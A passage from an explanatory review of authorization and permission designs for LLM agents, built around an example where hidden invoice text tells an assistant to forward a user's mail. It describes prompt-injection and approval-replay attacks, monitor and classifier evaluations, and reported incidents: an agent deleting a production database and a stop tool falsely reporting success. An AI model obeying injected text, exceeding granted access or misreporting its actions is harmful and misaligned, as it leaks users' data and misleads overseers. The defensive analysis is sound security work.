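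Finally, each service's model must translate the task into the correct rule. Sharma and colleagues argue that mistakes will usually cause an unnecessary prompt, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. This argument is convincing for random errors, but less so if the agent and the service use similar models and misread the request in the same way, because the agent's mistaken call would then match the service's rule.

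PAuth also requires services to report their own data truthfully and to have access to the text of the task. A service that doesn't adopt PAuth can sit behind a proxy that runs the checks and holds the OAuth tokens, but the protection then depends on the proxy.

### How IntentCap assigns each field to a source

PAuth tries to determine the exact value of every argument, while IntentCap, the prototype from Zheng and colleagues, determines which source may supply each value. IntentCap's approach works better for text that nobody can predict, such as a summary.

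In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two selected PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one GitHub issue in a named repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the spreadsheets and perhaps the text of the issue, but they may not choose the repository. IntentCap divides what the agent reads into four sources:

| Source | What it may supply | In this task |
|---|---|---|
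| User intent | The goal, selected objects, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the repository |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Extract, save and report |
| Tool schemas | The form of the call and the scope of its credentials | How to create an issue |
| Runtime environment | Values observed during the task | The contents of the tables |

Each field in a grant has one owner among these sources, and no other source may fill it. The checks work as follows:

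1. Software labels each input by where it arrives. User messages count as user intent, and tool results count as runtime environment. If a user pastes in a document, the prototype doesn't let the pasted text fill fields that carry authority.
2. Another component sets the upper limit of the agent's authority from what the user selected, named or approved.
3. A language model proposes a lease, a short-lived grant for a particular operation. The lease specifies the object, the arguments, how many times the agent may use it and when it expires.
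4. A deterministic checker verifies that each value came from the field's owner and that the lease stays within the user's limit. Only then can the operation proceed.

A lease in IntentCap can allow only operations within the existing limit, as with Progent's narrowings. Progent also allows an expansion if an approver accepts it, but in IntentCap any additional authority has to come from the user.

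Suppose one PDF contains a hidden instruction to create the issue in "attacker/repo". The model might propose a lease for that repository, but the checker would find no matching text in the user's message and refuse it. The checker would also refuse a lease that resulted from an accident, such as the agent mistaking a table heading for the repository's name after a program joined all the text from the PDFs.

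Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe events. In a separate test, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. They then merged the four sources into a single trusted one, and the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. In three tests that merged only two sources at a time, it wrongly accepted 43% to 50%.

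The checker relies on the labels, so a high error rate is expected when all the sources are merged. The tests that merged only two sources are more informative because they show that separating the user from everything else isn't enough. For example, tool descriptions need different authority from tool results.

All of these events are replays, so they show how the checker handles proposed actions but not how often an attack would succeed against a running agent. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested end-to-end attacks, the delay enforcement adds, or adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to mislead the labeling or the lease generation.

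### Checking arguments in a running agent

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, tested a related system, PACT, with running agents. PACT gives each argument a role, such as target or content, and requires a more trusted source for a target than for content. For example, a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient.

They also prove that a certain kind of whole-call check can't make this distinction. This kind of monitor either ignores the sources of a tool's arguments or blocks the call if any argument comes from an untrusted source. In a legitimate email, the user chooses the recipient and a web page supplies the body. In an attack, the page supplies both. A monitor that ignores sources allows the attack, and one that blocks untrusted arguments also blocks the legitimate email.

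In 17 controlled scenarios where the monitor knew every value's source, PACT made no errors. Fan and colleagues compared it with their own simplified version of CaMeL, a 2025 design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. That version stopped all eight attacks but also blocked six of the nine legitimate actions. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) classifies the original CaMeL as checking individual values, so the result may reflect the simplified version more than CaMeL itself.

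PACT did less well when software had to infer the roles and sources. On AgentDojo, the three strongest models completed 46.4% to 59.8% of tasks without a defence, 38.1% to 46.4% with PACT, and 28.9% to 30.9% with CaMeL. PACT stopped every attack on these models, but the benchmark run had only 27 attack tasks, and only one to three of them had succeeded against each undefended model, so the test is better evidence about lost usefulness than about added security. In a separate check on 20 real tools, PACT's software identified roles correctly 87.1% of the time and sources 77.4%.

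### Maya's message, one argument at a time

Maya's message to her accountant has the same structure as the email with the web page. The agent is allowed to take the total from the invoices, because she asked it to add them up, but it is not allowed to take the recipient from them.

With PAuth, the mail service might derive a slice like this:

```
Mail.send(from = Maya,
          to   = Contacts.find("accountant").address,
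          body = total of this month's invoices)
```

The contacts service signs the address it returns, so the mail service can check the recipient. If the agent follows the hidden instruction and tries to forward Maya's mail to the outside address, the call doesn't match and she gets a prompt.

The total is harder. If a service returned every invoice amount as a signed number, the mail service could calculate the sum itself. But Maya's invoices are emails, and a language model has to find the amounts in them. PAuth would treat the result as unpredictable and ask her to approve the message. She would probably also have to approve reading the linked file, since her request doesn't mention it. Two prompts are much better than 15, but for one of them Maya has to check a sum she wanted the agent to calculate.

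IntentCap could let the agent send the total without a prompt, because it lets the invoices fill a data field such as the body. It would refuse the outside address because Maya never named it as a destination. The accountant's address is also a problem, because Maya wrote only "my accountant" and the address comes from a contact lookup. Zheng and colleagues make an exception for "user-authorized selectors", which might cover this phrase. If it doesn't, Maya would have to select the contact herself.

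*ToolFence* (2026) has a more explicit rule for such lookups. If the user asked the agent to get a value from a named source, the value is authorized when it comes from that source. A language model applies this rule to each call, so the decisions are less predictable than a fixed checker's.

Many ordinary tasks require an agent to look up values that aren't in the request, so a rule that accepted only values written in the request would block them. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) compared the correct tool calls in AgentDojo with the wording of the requests. Of 81 sensitive arguments, such as recipients and amounts, 44 appeared in the files, messages or other data available to the agent but not in the request. One request asked for "the same participants as the Introductory meeting". With a narrower definition of "sensitive", the count was 25 of 57. The comparison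 only matched text, so it can't show where an agent would get each value.

### Trusted sources and wrong values

A lookup can also return the wrong value without any attack. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, but the user never authorized that recipient.

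The IntentFlow evaluation included 50 cases in which a trusted source supplied the wrong value. A checker that looked only at sources allowed all 50. A stricter one, which required the value to appear in the request, blocked all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. IntentFlow, which uses hand-written lists to translate phrases like "my manager" into addresses, blocked all 50 wrong values and accepted all 50 legitimate tasks. The researchers gave it the correct intent for each task, so the test doesn't show how well it would infer that intent from a request.

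For Maya, PAuth would stop the agent from choosing a different contact, because the mail service would require the result of looking up "accountant". But PAuth wouldn't detect that the entry still contained her previous accountant's address, since the contacts service would sign that address too.

Checking recipients also does little about harmful text sent to the right person. In another test by Ameur and colleagues, IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on arguments such as recipients and file paths, but 24 of 32 attacks on content and similar fields succeeded, altering email subjects, event descriptions and file contents.

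If a hidden instruction added new bank details to Maya's message, IntentCap would probably let them through, because it allows the invoices to supply text for the body. PAuth would catch the addition if it could compute the entire body, because the message wouldn't match the computed text. More likely, PAuth would ask Maya to approve the message, and she might notice the bank details. Neither system would detect the padded invoice, because its amount would come from the right source.

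### Authorization and access control

Sharma and colleagues distinguish access control from authorization. Access control sets limits that apply to every task, such as a maximum of $500 per payment. Authorization determines what an agent may do for a particular user on a particular task. If the user asks the agent to pay $100, a payment of $499 is within the general limit but violates the authorization.

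The distinction also works in the other direction. If the user asks for a payment of $600, the task authorizes it but the general limit forbids it. An operation a should therefore proceed only if both conditions hold:

Allowed(a) = WithinRules(a) ∧ ImpliedByTask(a).

Ahn and Lee similarly separate two conditions, whether the data comes from an acceptable source and whether the task authorizes the action. An agent may still send a file from an approved source to the wrong person, or send the wrong file to an approved recipient.

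The terms "authorization" and "access control" are less settled. Surapani and colleagues define authorization as the decision about whether an action is allowed, and access control as the model and mechanism that express and enforce that decision. By that definition, PAuth's authorization rules are a form of access control.

Sharma and colleagues also misclassify Progent as access control that enforces rules written independently of the task. Progent can enforce a policy that an administrator writes in advance, but it can also generate one from Maya's request and narrow the permitted recipient to her accountant, which is authorization in their sense. A single checker can enforce both kinds of rule, so the distinction depends on who sets each rule and how long it lasts. Permission to pay Bob $100 should expire once the payment is made, but an administrator's $500 limit should remain.

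## Grants made while the task runs

A run-time grant limits when the agent holds a right as well as what the right allows. Without that limit, the agent might hold even a narrow right, such as sending one message to Maya's accountant, from its first tool call to its last. Some designs withhold a right that the task permits until the step that uses it. Others give the agent a right that nobody had agreed to in advance, because the task turned out to need it. Maya's task did when one invoice linked to a file in her shared drive. Under the step test, both are run-time grants, but only the second needs somebody's agreement.

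### Narrowing and widening

Let G be the set of rights that Maya has agreed to for the task, and let H(s) be the rights her agent holds at step s. A grant is a narrowing if it opens a right that is already in G, and a widening if it opens one that is not. As long as a system makes only narrowing grants,

H(s) ⊆ G for every step s.

Narrowing the agent's rights to part of G needs no new consent, because Maya has already agreed to all of G. The component that opens and closes rights may misjudge the step, or a hijacked agent may claim to be ready to send when it isn't. At worst, the agent then holds all of G at once, as it would have without run-time grants. Widening the agent's rights beyond G removes that limit, so someone entitled to agree to the new right has to do so, either at that moment or in advance.

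Maya's request covers 14 of the 15 calls:

| Action | In G? | Kind of grant | New consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the accountant | Yes | Narrowing | No |
| Read the 12 invoices | Yes | Narrowing | No |
| Read the linked file | No | Widening | Yes |
| Send the total to the accountant | Yes | Narrowing | No |
| Forward her mail to the outside address | No | Widening | Yes, and she should refuse |

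If the agent kept all four rights it needs throughout the job, it would hold each one for 15 calls, for a total of 60. If it holds each right only during the calls that use it, the total falls to 15, and it holds the right to send for one call instead of 15. It then can't send anything while it reads the invoice with the hidden instruction.

Hidden text stays in the agent's context after the call that read it. If the last step grants the right to send mail to any address, the agent can still act on that text and forward the user's mail. Granting the right late therefore adds little protection unless the grant also fixes the recipient. With the recipient fixed, the delay mainly prevents mistakes, such as sending a message with a half-finished total.

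The distinction also depends on how accurately the system represents G. If a language model wrote the policy from Maya's sentence and she never read it, G contains the rights the model inferred she had agreed to. If the model added a right by mistake, the agent's use of that right will look like a narrowing, and nobody will ask her about it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* makes a related distinction between systems that ask the user about every action and systems that ask only after a checker finds a violation. With the second kind, Maya would see at most two prompts, one for the file and one for the outside address. Commercial agents tend to ask more often. In a review of five commercial agents in May and June 2026, four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. In its chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission policy covered, and the reviewers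 found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

### What a 93% approval rate measures

Frequent prompts are a security problem if people stop reading them. As evidence, Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from a March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic mentions it briefly while arguing for a feature that replaces most of the prompts, and doesn't say how many users or prompts it counted, over what period, or how.

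The figure suggests that a prompt rarely changes what the agent does. The agent may mostly ask to do harmless things, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless. Suppose Maya's assistant asked her about each of its 15 calls and then about forwarding her mail. If she read each prompt and decided correctly, she would refuse only the forwarding and approve 15 of 16 prompts, or 94%.

Measuring how carefully people review permission requests requires counting how many bad ones they refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test. A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early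 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93% figure, and the decline over a session fits the usual account of approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because they were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on several paid plans, so it had an interest in the outcome.

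The same post gives a newer approval rate of 97%, but says users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole jobs. This shows that the same users will say no to some kinds of request. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because people may want to change a plan more often than they want to stop a command.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that choices like "always allow" keep widening an agent's rights, and that no product has a principled way to narrow them again. It links an incident in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, to a configuration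 that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work.

### Letting a classifier decide

Claude Code's automated reviewer is a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks risky actions in the user's place. Edits inside the project and file reads don't need its approval. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the tool results so that neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's text can sway the classifier toward a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

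The classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands from the tester study than the testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed only 6 that they refused. Both the classifier and the testers allowed the remaining 110, about a tenth of the total.

For an earlier test on real cases, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't cover overwriting the project's shared history. In the terms used above, the classifier counted a right as part of G when it wasn't, and so treated a widening as a narrowing.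 With only 52 cases, the 17% is a rough figure, but this kind of error is worrying because an approver's main job is to decide what a consent covers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the difference may come from who used each mode and for what.

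A classifier of this kind would have trouble judging whether the agent should open Maya's linked file, because it would see that she never mentioned the file but not that one of her invoices links to it. Anthropic accepts this drawback. In one of its examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a computing cluster and picks the job with the closest name. The classifier should block the cancellation, because the user may have meant another job. Including the search results or Maya's invoice in the classifier's input would show why the agent chose that job or file, but it would also expose the classifier to anything an attacker had written there.

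### Predicting the user's answer

An automated assistant could instead learn from what a person has approved before. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tried this for decisions about sharing personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with tools, such as a travel booking service. For each kind of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. Five questions included data that the request didn't need.

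The predictor combines two methods. A language model receives the person's age group, education, attitudes to privacy and AI, and past decisions, and predicts the next one. Collaborative filtering, a technique common in product recommendations, adds predictions based on people who answered similarly. Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions from 181 participants:

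| Past questions available | Accuracy | Granted, of those the person refused | Refused, of those the person granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Answers to the first one to four questions raise the predictor's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, more than all the later answers together. Without any history, the predictor is less accurate than a program that always approves, which would be right 69.3% of the time because people chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. That program would also share everything people wanted to withhold, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of an approver's safety.

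When the predictor acted only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of the decisions, leaving the user to make the rest. It might spare users fewer decisions in real use, because the test left out every decision that a participant made for one occasion only, and those were probably harder to predict.

Accuracy here means agreement with the participants, who often shared too much. When they mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers would also share too much. Participants became more cautious when the assistant asked for data it didn't need, and the share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%.

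Maya's linked file resembles the requests that the predictor handled worst. The predictor's accuracy for cloud drives was 76.4%, tied with text messages for the lowest of any tool, and it refused 31.4% of the cloud drive requests that people had granted. More history might correct that, but it wouldn't show whether this file belongs to this job. If Maya had always let her assistant read the drive, the predictor would probably also let it read a file that an attacker had named.

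### One approval for one action

After someone approves an action, the approval has to reach the program that carries it out. A hijacked agent can interfere by changing the action or reusing the approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that its author, an independent researcher, found both weaknesses in his own software.

An early version let the agent get approval for a harmless file of commands and then replace its contents. In a test of seven such substitutions, two deleted a decoy file. When the repaired version approves a file, it computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The program that runs the file checks the digest again just before running it. With this repair, none of the seven substitutions ran. In a larger set of 31 attacks on approvals, adding the second digest check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

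Replay is a different attack, which a digest can't detect. If Maya approves one $100 payment to Bob, a second, unapproved payment has the same digest because every detail is the same. Making each approval single-use raised the share of replays blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

An approval p should therefore allow an action a only if

digest(a) = digest(p), and p is unused.

The program that carries out the action should record which approvals have been used, because if a separate component kept that record and failed, a used approval would still look valid. This software treats a request as refused if nobody answers it within a fixed time.

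A tool failure can use up a single-use grant. If the connection drops after the program has recorded the use, the agent must ask Maya again about the same message. Exact matching ensures only that the message sent is the one she approved, so if she clicks through a prompt with the wrong recipient, the software will send the message to that recipient. IntentCap's leases put similar limits on grants that the user's request already covers.

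### Elastic least privilege

An approval for each action takes no account of what the agent already holds. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme called elastic least privilege, in which software decides most requests within limits that an owner sets beforehand. It gives each agent three limits:

- The baseline B is the set of rights the agent holds at rest, at no cost.
- The envelope V contains the baseline and is the most the agent may hold unless the owner changes the policy.
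- The ceiling C forbids certain combinations of rights. The organization's security staff set it, and no budget can buy a way past it.

The envelope is a form of advance consent. If Maya's envelope includes her shared drive, her agent can read the linked file without asking her. But an envelope has to cover many different tasks, so it is much weaker evidence than a request of what she wants now. That is why Parkinson and colleagues attach a penalty to every permission the agent holds above its baseline.

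The agent requests extra rights from an issuer, a program outside the model that hands out short-lived credentials. Each grant is a lease on one kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to a particular repository. Each operation has a power w, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A lease lasts at most L/w, so if L is 60 minutes, a read lease can last up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20. The rights end when the lease expires, the agent releases them, or the agent's budget runs out.

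At any moment, the agent pays for all its leases at the rate

ρ = s × Σ h(g) × w(g),

where the sum covers every grant g above the baseline. The factor h(g), called hardening, makes repeated requests more expensive:

h(g) = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−age/T).

The sum covers all the agent's earlier requests, including refused ones, and "age" is the time since each request. With λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes, a request just made adds 0.25 to h, and one made 30 minutes ago adds 0.125. The factor s, called stiffness, depends on how close the agent is to the ceiling.

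The payments come from a budget that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget could support the new rate for a set time, which is ten minutes in the paper's example. If a request is within the envelope and the ceiling but the budget could not support it for that long, the issuer passes it to the owner.

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of charging for access to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which proposed giving employees tokens to spend on access to secret documents. Later schemes for people relied partly on users saving their budget to avoid an audit. An agent does not fear an audit, so the issuer must enforce the budget. But an agent can compare the charge for every action without tiring.

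### The Agents Rule of Two

For most of their ceiling, Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user blindly confirms a warning.

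The stiffness s comes from the same three properties. If φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has, taking the largest such fraction when there are several combinations, then

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

The value of s is 1.5 when one of the three properties is present and 3 when two are. Before calculating a cost, the issuer refuses any right that would add the third.

In this scheme, a session keeps each property even after the right it came from has expired. This addresses the weakness of time limits in Maya's example, where the right to read an invoice ends but the hidden instruction stays in the context. The session ends only when the system discards that context, and the agent can't start a new session itself.

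On this point the ceiling is stricter than Meta's own version. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then read private data, provided the system first switched off its external communication. Under elastic least privilege, the session would still count as having an external channel, so the issuer would refuse the private data. Parkinson and colleagues justify keeping properties by noting that information outlives the right to read it. That is a good reason for untrusted input and private data, but a weaker one for a channel that the system has closed. (An agent could have used the channel to set up a lasting leak, such as a forwarding rule, but that would be a separate argument.)

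### A build fix for 93 units

The worked example returns to the coding assistant with the GitHub token. Its baseline lets it read the issues in two public repositories, A and D. Strangers can write those issues, so the session has untrusted input from the start and s is 1.5. At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. The agent first requests permission to read the code, finds the fault, requests permission to write, and releases both rights once it has made the fix:

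| Minutes | Rights above the baseline | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read A's code | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write A's code | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| Whole task | | | 93 |

Writing to a public repository adds an external channel, so s doubles to 3. That also doubles the price of the agent's existing read right. The 1.22 is the hardening on the second request, which comes six minutes after the first.

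If the agent had asked for both rights at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have paid 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, or 240 in total. Most of the saving comes from returning the rights early. If it had asked for both at the start but returned them after the same 12 minutes, it would have paid 144. If it had asked for read access first but then kept both rights until the 20-minute write lease ran out, it would have paid about 288, more than if it had asked for both at the start.

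These numbers are illustrative, since Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to make the model's behavior visible. They present elastic least privilege as a proposal, which they have tested in a short simulation but not on real agents. The agent would see the cost of each option, the cost of rights it isn't using, and the reason for any refusal. Their main open question is whether it would act on this information. It might ignore the costs, or avoid them so strongly that it fails to finish the task. In the ToolPrivBench rerun, cost labels on tools only partly changed agents' choices.

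### The same budget under attack

In the simulation's next task, the user asks for a summary of the issues in D, and one issue contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent requests access to one private repository per minute. Each request raises the cost of the next, from 3.5 units per minute at first to 49.3 by the eighth. At minute 96, the agent tries to publish through a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. The issuer refuses because the session already has untrusted input and private data.

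The agent's remaining budget doesn't cover a ninth repository, so the issuer sends that request to the owner and adds the later ones to it. The owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary, which is much easier to recognize as an attack than 22 separate prompts. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

The ceiling prevented the leak. The budget only limited how much the agent could read, and it still held eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. The general guarantee has the same limitation. Let e be the total power of the agent's grants above the baseline. Over any period,

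∫ e dt ≤ budget at the start + refill + any extra the owner approves.

The example's budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute, so an agent can use at most 900 in an hour without the owner's help. With two of the three properties present, that would cover five read rights held for the whole hour, before hardening. An agent can copy a secret in seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the ceiling, or requiring approval for each use, to protect anything whose misuse can't be undone.

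The guarantee also holds only if everything the agent can do goes through the issuer. A tool that keeps its own token would break this assumption, and the issuer wouldn't detect it. The budget creates a new weakness too, since a hijacked agent can use it up and block the user's real work.

### Maya's message under the ceiling

Maya's small job has all three properties. Outsiders wrote the invoices, her mailbox is private, and the agent has to send a message. The issuer would therefore refuse the last call, even though she asked for it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their ceiling interferes with legitimate work like this, and they would have the owner approve an exception for each use.

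This seems to contradict the claim that a narrowing needs no new consent, since G included the right to write to Maya's accountant from the start. But she agreed to a message containing the correct total, and she hasn't seen what the agent wrote after reading text from strangers. The prompt lets her check it. Her approval should cover only that exact message and work only once.

Meta discusses a similar assistant, Email-Bot, and offers a way to avoid the prompt. Email-Bot can read untrusted mail in a private inbox if it can send new messages only to trusted recipients. In Maya's case, a rule could allow new messages only to the accountant. The hidden instruction would then fail without any decision from her, but she would lose the chance to notice false bank details in the message.

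The linked file is simpler. If the shared drive is in Maya's envelope, the agent can lease the right to read that one file. The session already has two properties from the mailbox, so the lease uses 3 units per minute before hardening. If the drive is outside the envelope, the issuer refuses the lease, and Maya has to change the policy or do without the invoice.

If her suppliers started linking to the drive every month, the issuer's log would show the same lease in task after task, and the scheme would propose adding the right to the agent's baseline. An "always allow" button can add a right after a single click, but this scheme proposes one only after repeated use and only if it stays within the ceiling. It also proposes removing baseline rights that the agent stops using. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that the agent often needs a right but not that it is safe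 for the agent to hold it all the time.

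## Rights handed to sub-agents for a subtask

An agent often hands part of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts with separate instructions. Maya's assistant could start one to read and add up the invoices, then send the total itself. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) explain in *DelegateGuard* that sub-agents can specialize and that splitting up work can make it faster and cheaper. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, an ordinary sub-agent also starts without its parent's context, so it can judge a question afresh. By default, Claude Code runs up to 20 sub-agents at once and nests them up to three layers deep.

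Every handover of a subtask requires a decision about which rights to give the sub-agent (the child), because it needs some rights to do its part. Information about the user's request can also be lost in the handover. Surapani and colleagues describe a parent agent that passes on only a partial summary of the task, and a child that calls a tool with a credential identifying the software but not the user. The service can verify where the call came from, but can't connect it to anything the user authorized.

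### Passing on everything, or less

The simplest arrangement gives the child all of its parent's rights. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) contrasts this full delegation with scoped delegation, under which the child may use only some of its parent's actions and resources. Passing on fewer rights than one holds is attenuation. Software usually enforces a weaker rule,

Rights(child) ⊆ Rights(parent),

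which prevents a child from gaining rights but still lets a parent pass on everything.

Maya's task shows why a parent should pass on less:

| Right | Assistant | Sub-agent that adds up the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the accountant | Yes | No |
| Read this month's 12 invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Read the linked file | If Maya allows it | If Maya allows it |
| Send the total to the accountant | Yes | No |

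The sub-agent makes 13 of the 15 calls and handles all the text from outsiders. If it inherited a right to send mail to any address, it could obey the hidden instruction. Without a right to send mail, it can't forward anything.

The sub-agent could still copy the hidden instruction into its report to the assistant, which can send mail. The assistant would be safer if the software accepted only a number from the sub-agent, since the worst outcome would then be a wrong total. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly says that confidential data can leak through free text between agents, and that a fixed format reduces this risk without removing it.

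A parent agent can also leak information to its sub-agent. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that a ceiling on a sub-agent's rights limits what it can obtain for itself, but not what its parent tells it. If the assistant pasted Maya's whole mailbox into the sub-agent's instructions, the sub-agent would have all her mail without any right to read it.

Rights with a numerical limit need another rule. Suppose Maya lets her assistant send one message, and it gives two sub-agents the right to send one each. Neither sub-agent can send more than the assistant was allowed to, but together they can send two. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of all the sub-agents add up to no more than what remains of the parent agent's budget.

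Surapani and colleagues find that early proposals agree on narrowing rights at each handover, but caution that a few sources share this intuition and it is not yet a settled consensus.

### How DelegateGuard narrows a grant

DelegateGuard puts these limits into a monitor, a checker outside the model:

1. A trusted program, the adapter, turns the user's authorization into a root grant. The prototype uses a template for each kind of task. A new outside destination needs the user's confirmation or an organization's rule.
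2. When a parent wants to hand over work, it requests a child grant. The monitor issues it only if no part of it exceeds the parent's grant.
3. Agents propose operations, and the monitor compares each one that moves data with the grant of the agent proposing it.
4. When someone revokes a grant, the monitor also revokes every grant that descends from it.

For Maya's task, the grants might look like this:

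| Dimension | Assistant's root grant | Sub-agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | invoices | invoices/total |
| Data labels | invoice, contact | invoice |
| Operations | read, calculate, transmit, delegate | read, calculate, transmit |
| Destinations | the accountant, the assistant | the assistant |
| Depth (further handovers allowed) | 1 | 0 |

The monitor issues a child grant c from a parent grant p only if

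- purpose(c) is the same as purpose(p) or lies within it;
- labels(c) ⊆ labels(p), and likewise for operations and destinations;
- depth(c) < depth(p).

The sub-agent keeps the "transmit" operation because DelegateGuard treats a message to another agent as a transmission. The sub-agent's list of destinations prevents it from writing to the accountant or the attacker.

A parent can still grant more than a subtask needs, because a child grant that copied everything except the depth would meet these conditions. DelegateGuard therefore guarantees that a child stays within the user's authorization, but whether the child's rights fit its subtask depends on what the parent requests.

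Revocation matters because a sub-agent may keep working after the user cancels the task. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running. Under DelegateGuard, such a process could keep running, but the monitor would refuse its next attempt to move data. Revocation may reach a disconnected agent late, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants for high-risk rights.

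### DelegateGuard's tests

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks from five office workflows, such as summarizing a contract. They planted instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. The attacks were designed to send data to an unapproved destination, give a sub-agent more rights than its parent, or act after a revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate operations. This confirms that the code follows its rules, but any correct implementation of those rules would get the same score.

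The monitor is useful because the language models tested usually proposed the attacker's action. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of them. Tran-Truong and colleagues then let agents running Qwen talk to each other and revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks.

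All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's legitimate destination is a public comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks, because it compares the agent, purpose, labels, operation and destination with the grant but doesn't check the content. If it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains a secret, provided the other details match.

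A test with 26 attacks also compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences. Most of the attacks stayed within the agent's granted rights. DelegateGuard and a fixed list of allowed destinations each let 3 leaks through. A program that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate transmissions.

In two further tests of five attacks each, DelegateGuard blocked every attack and the fixed list blocked none. In one test, an agent acted after the user had cancelled its task. In the other, an agent sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. A simple list may be nearly as good against ordinary leaks, and the main advantage of tracking grants is that they end when they should and cover only certain data.

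Mistakes in the root grant undo much of this protection. Adding one unneeded outside destination let 30 of the 45 original attacks succeed, because the monitor enforced the grant as written. Omitting the "transmit" operation from the grant blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Token exchange can record every party in a delegation chain, but *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that this doesn't reduce the rights passed along the chain. A token that lists Maya, her assistant and the sub-agent still lets the sub-agent send mail if the token's scopes include sending.

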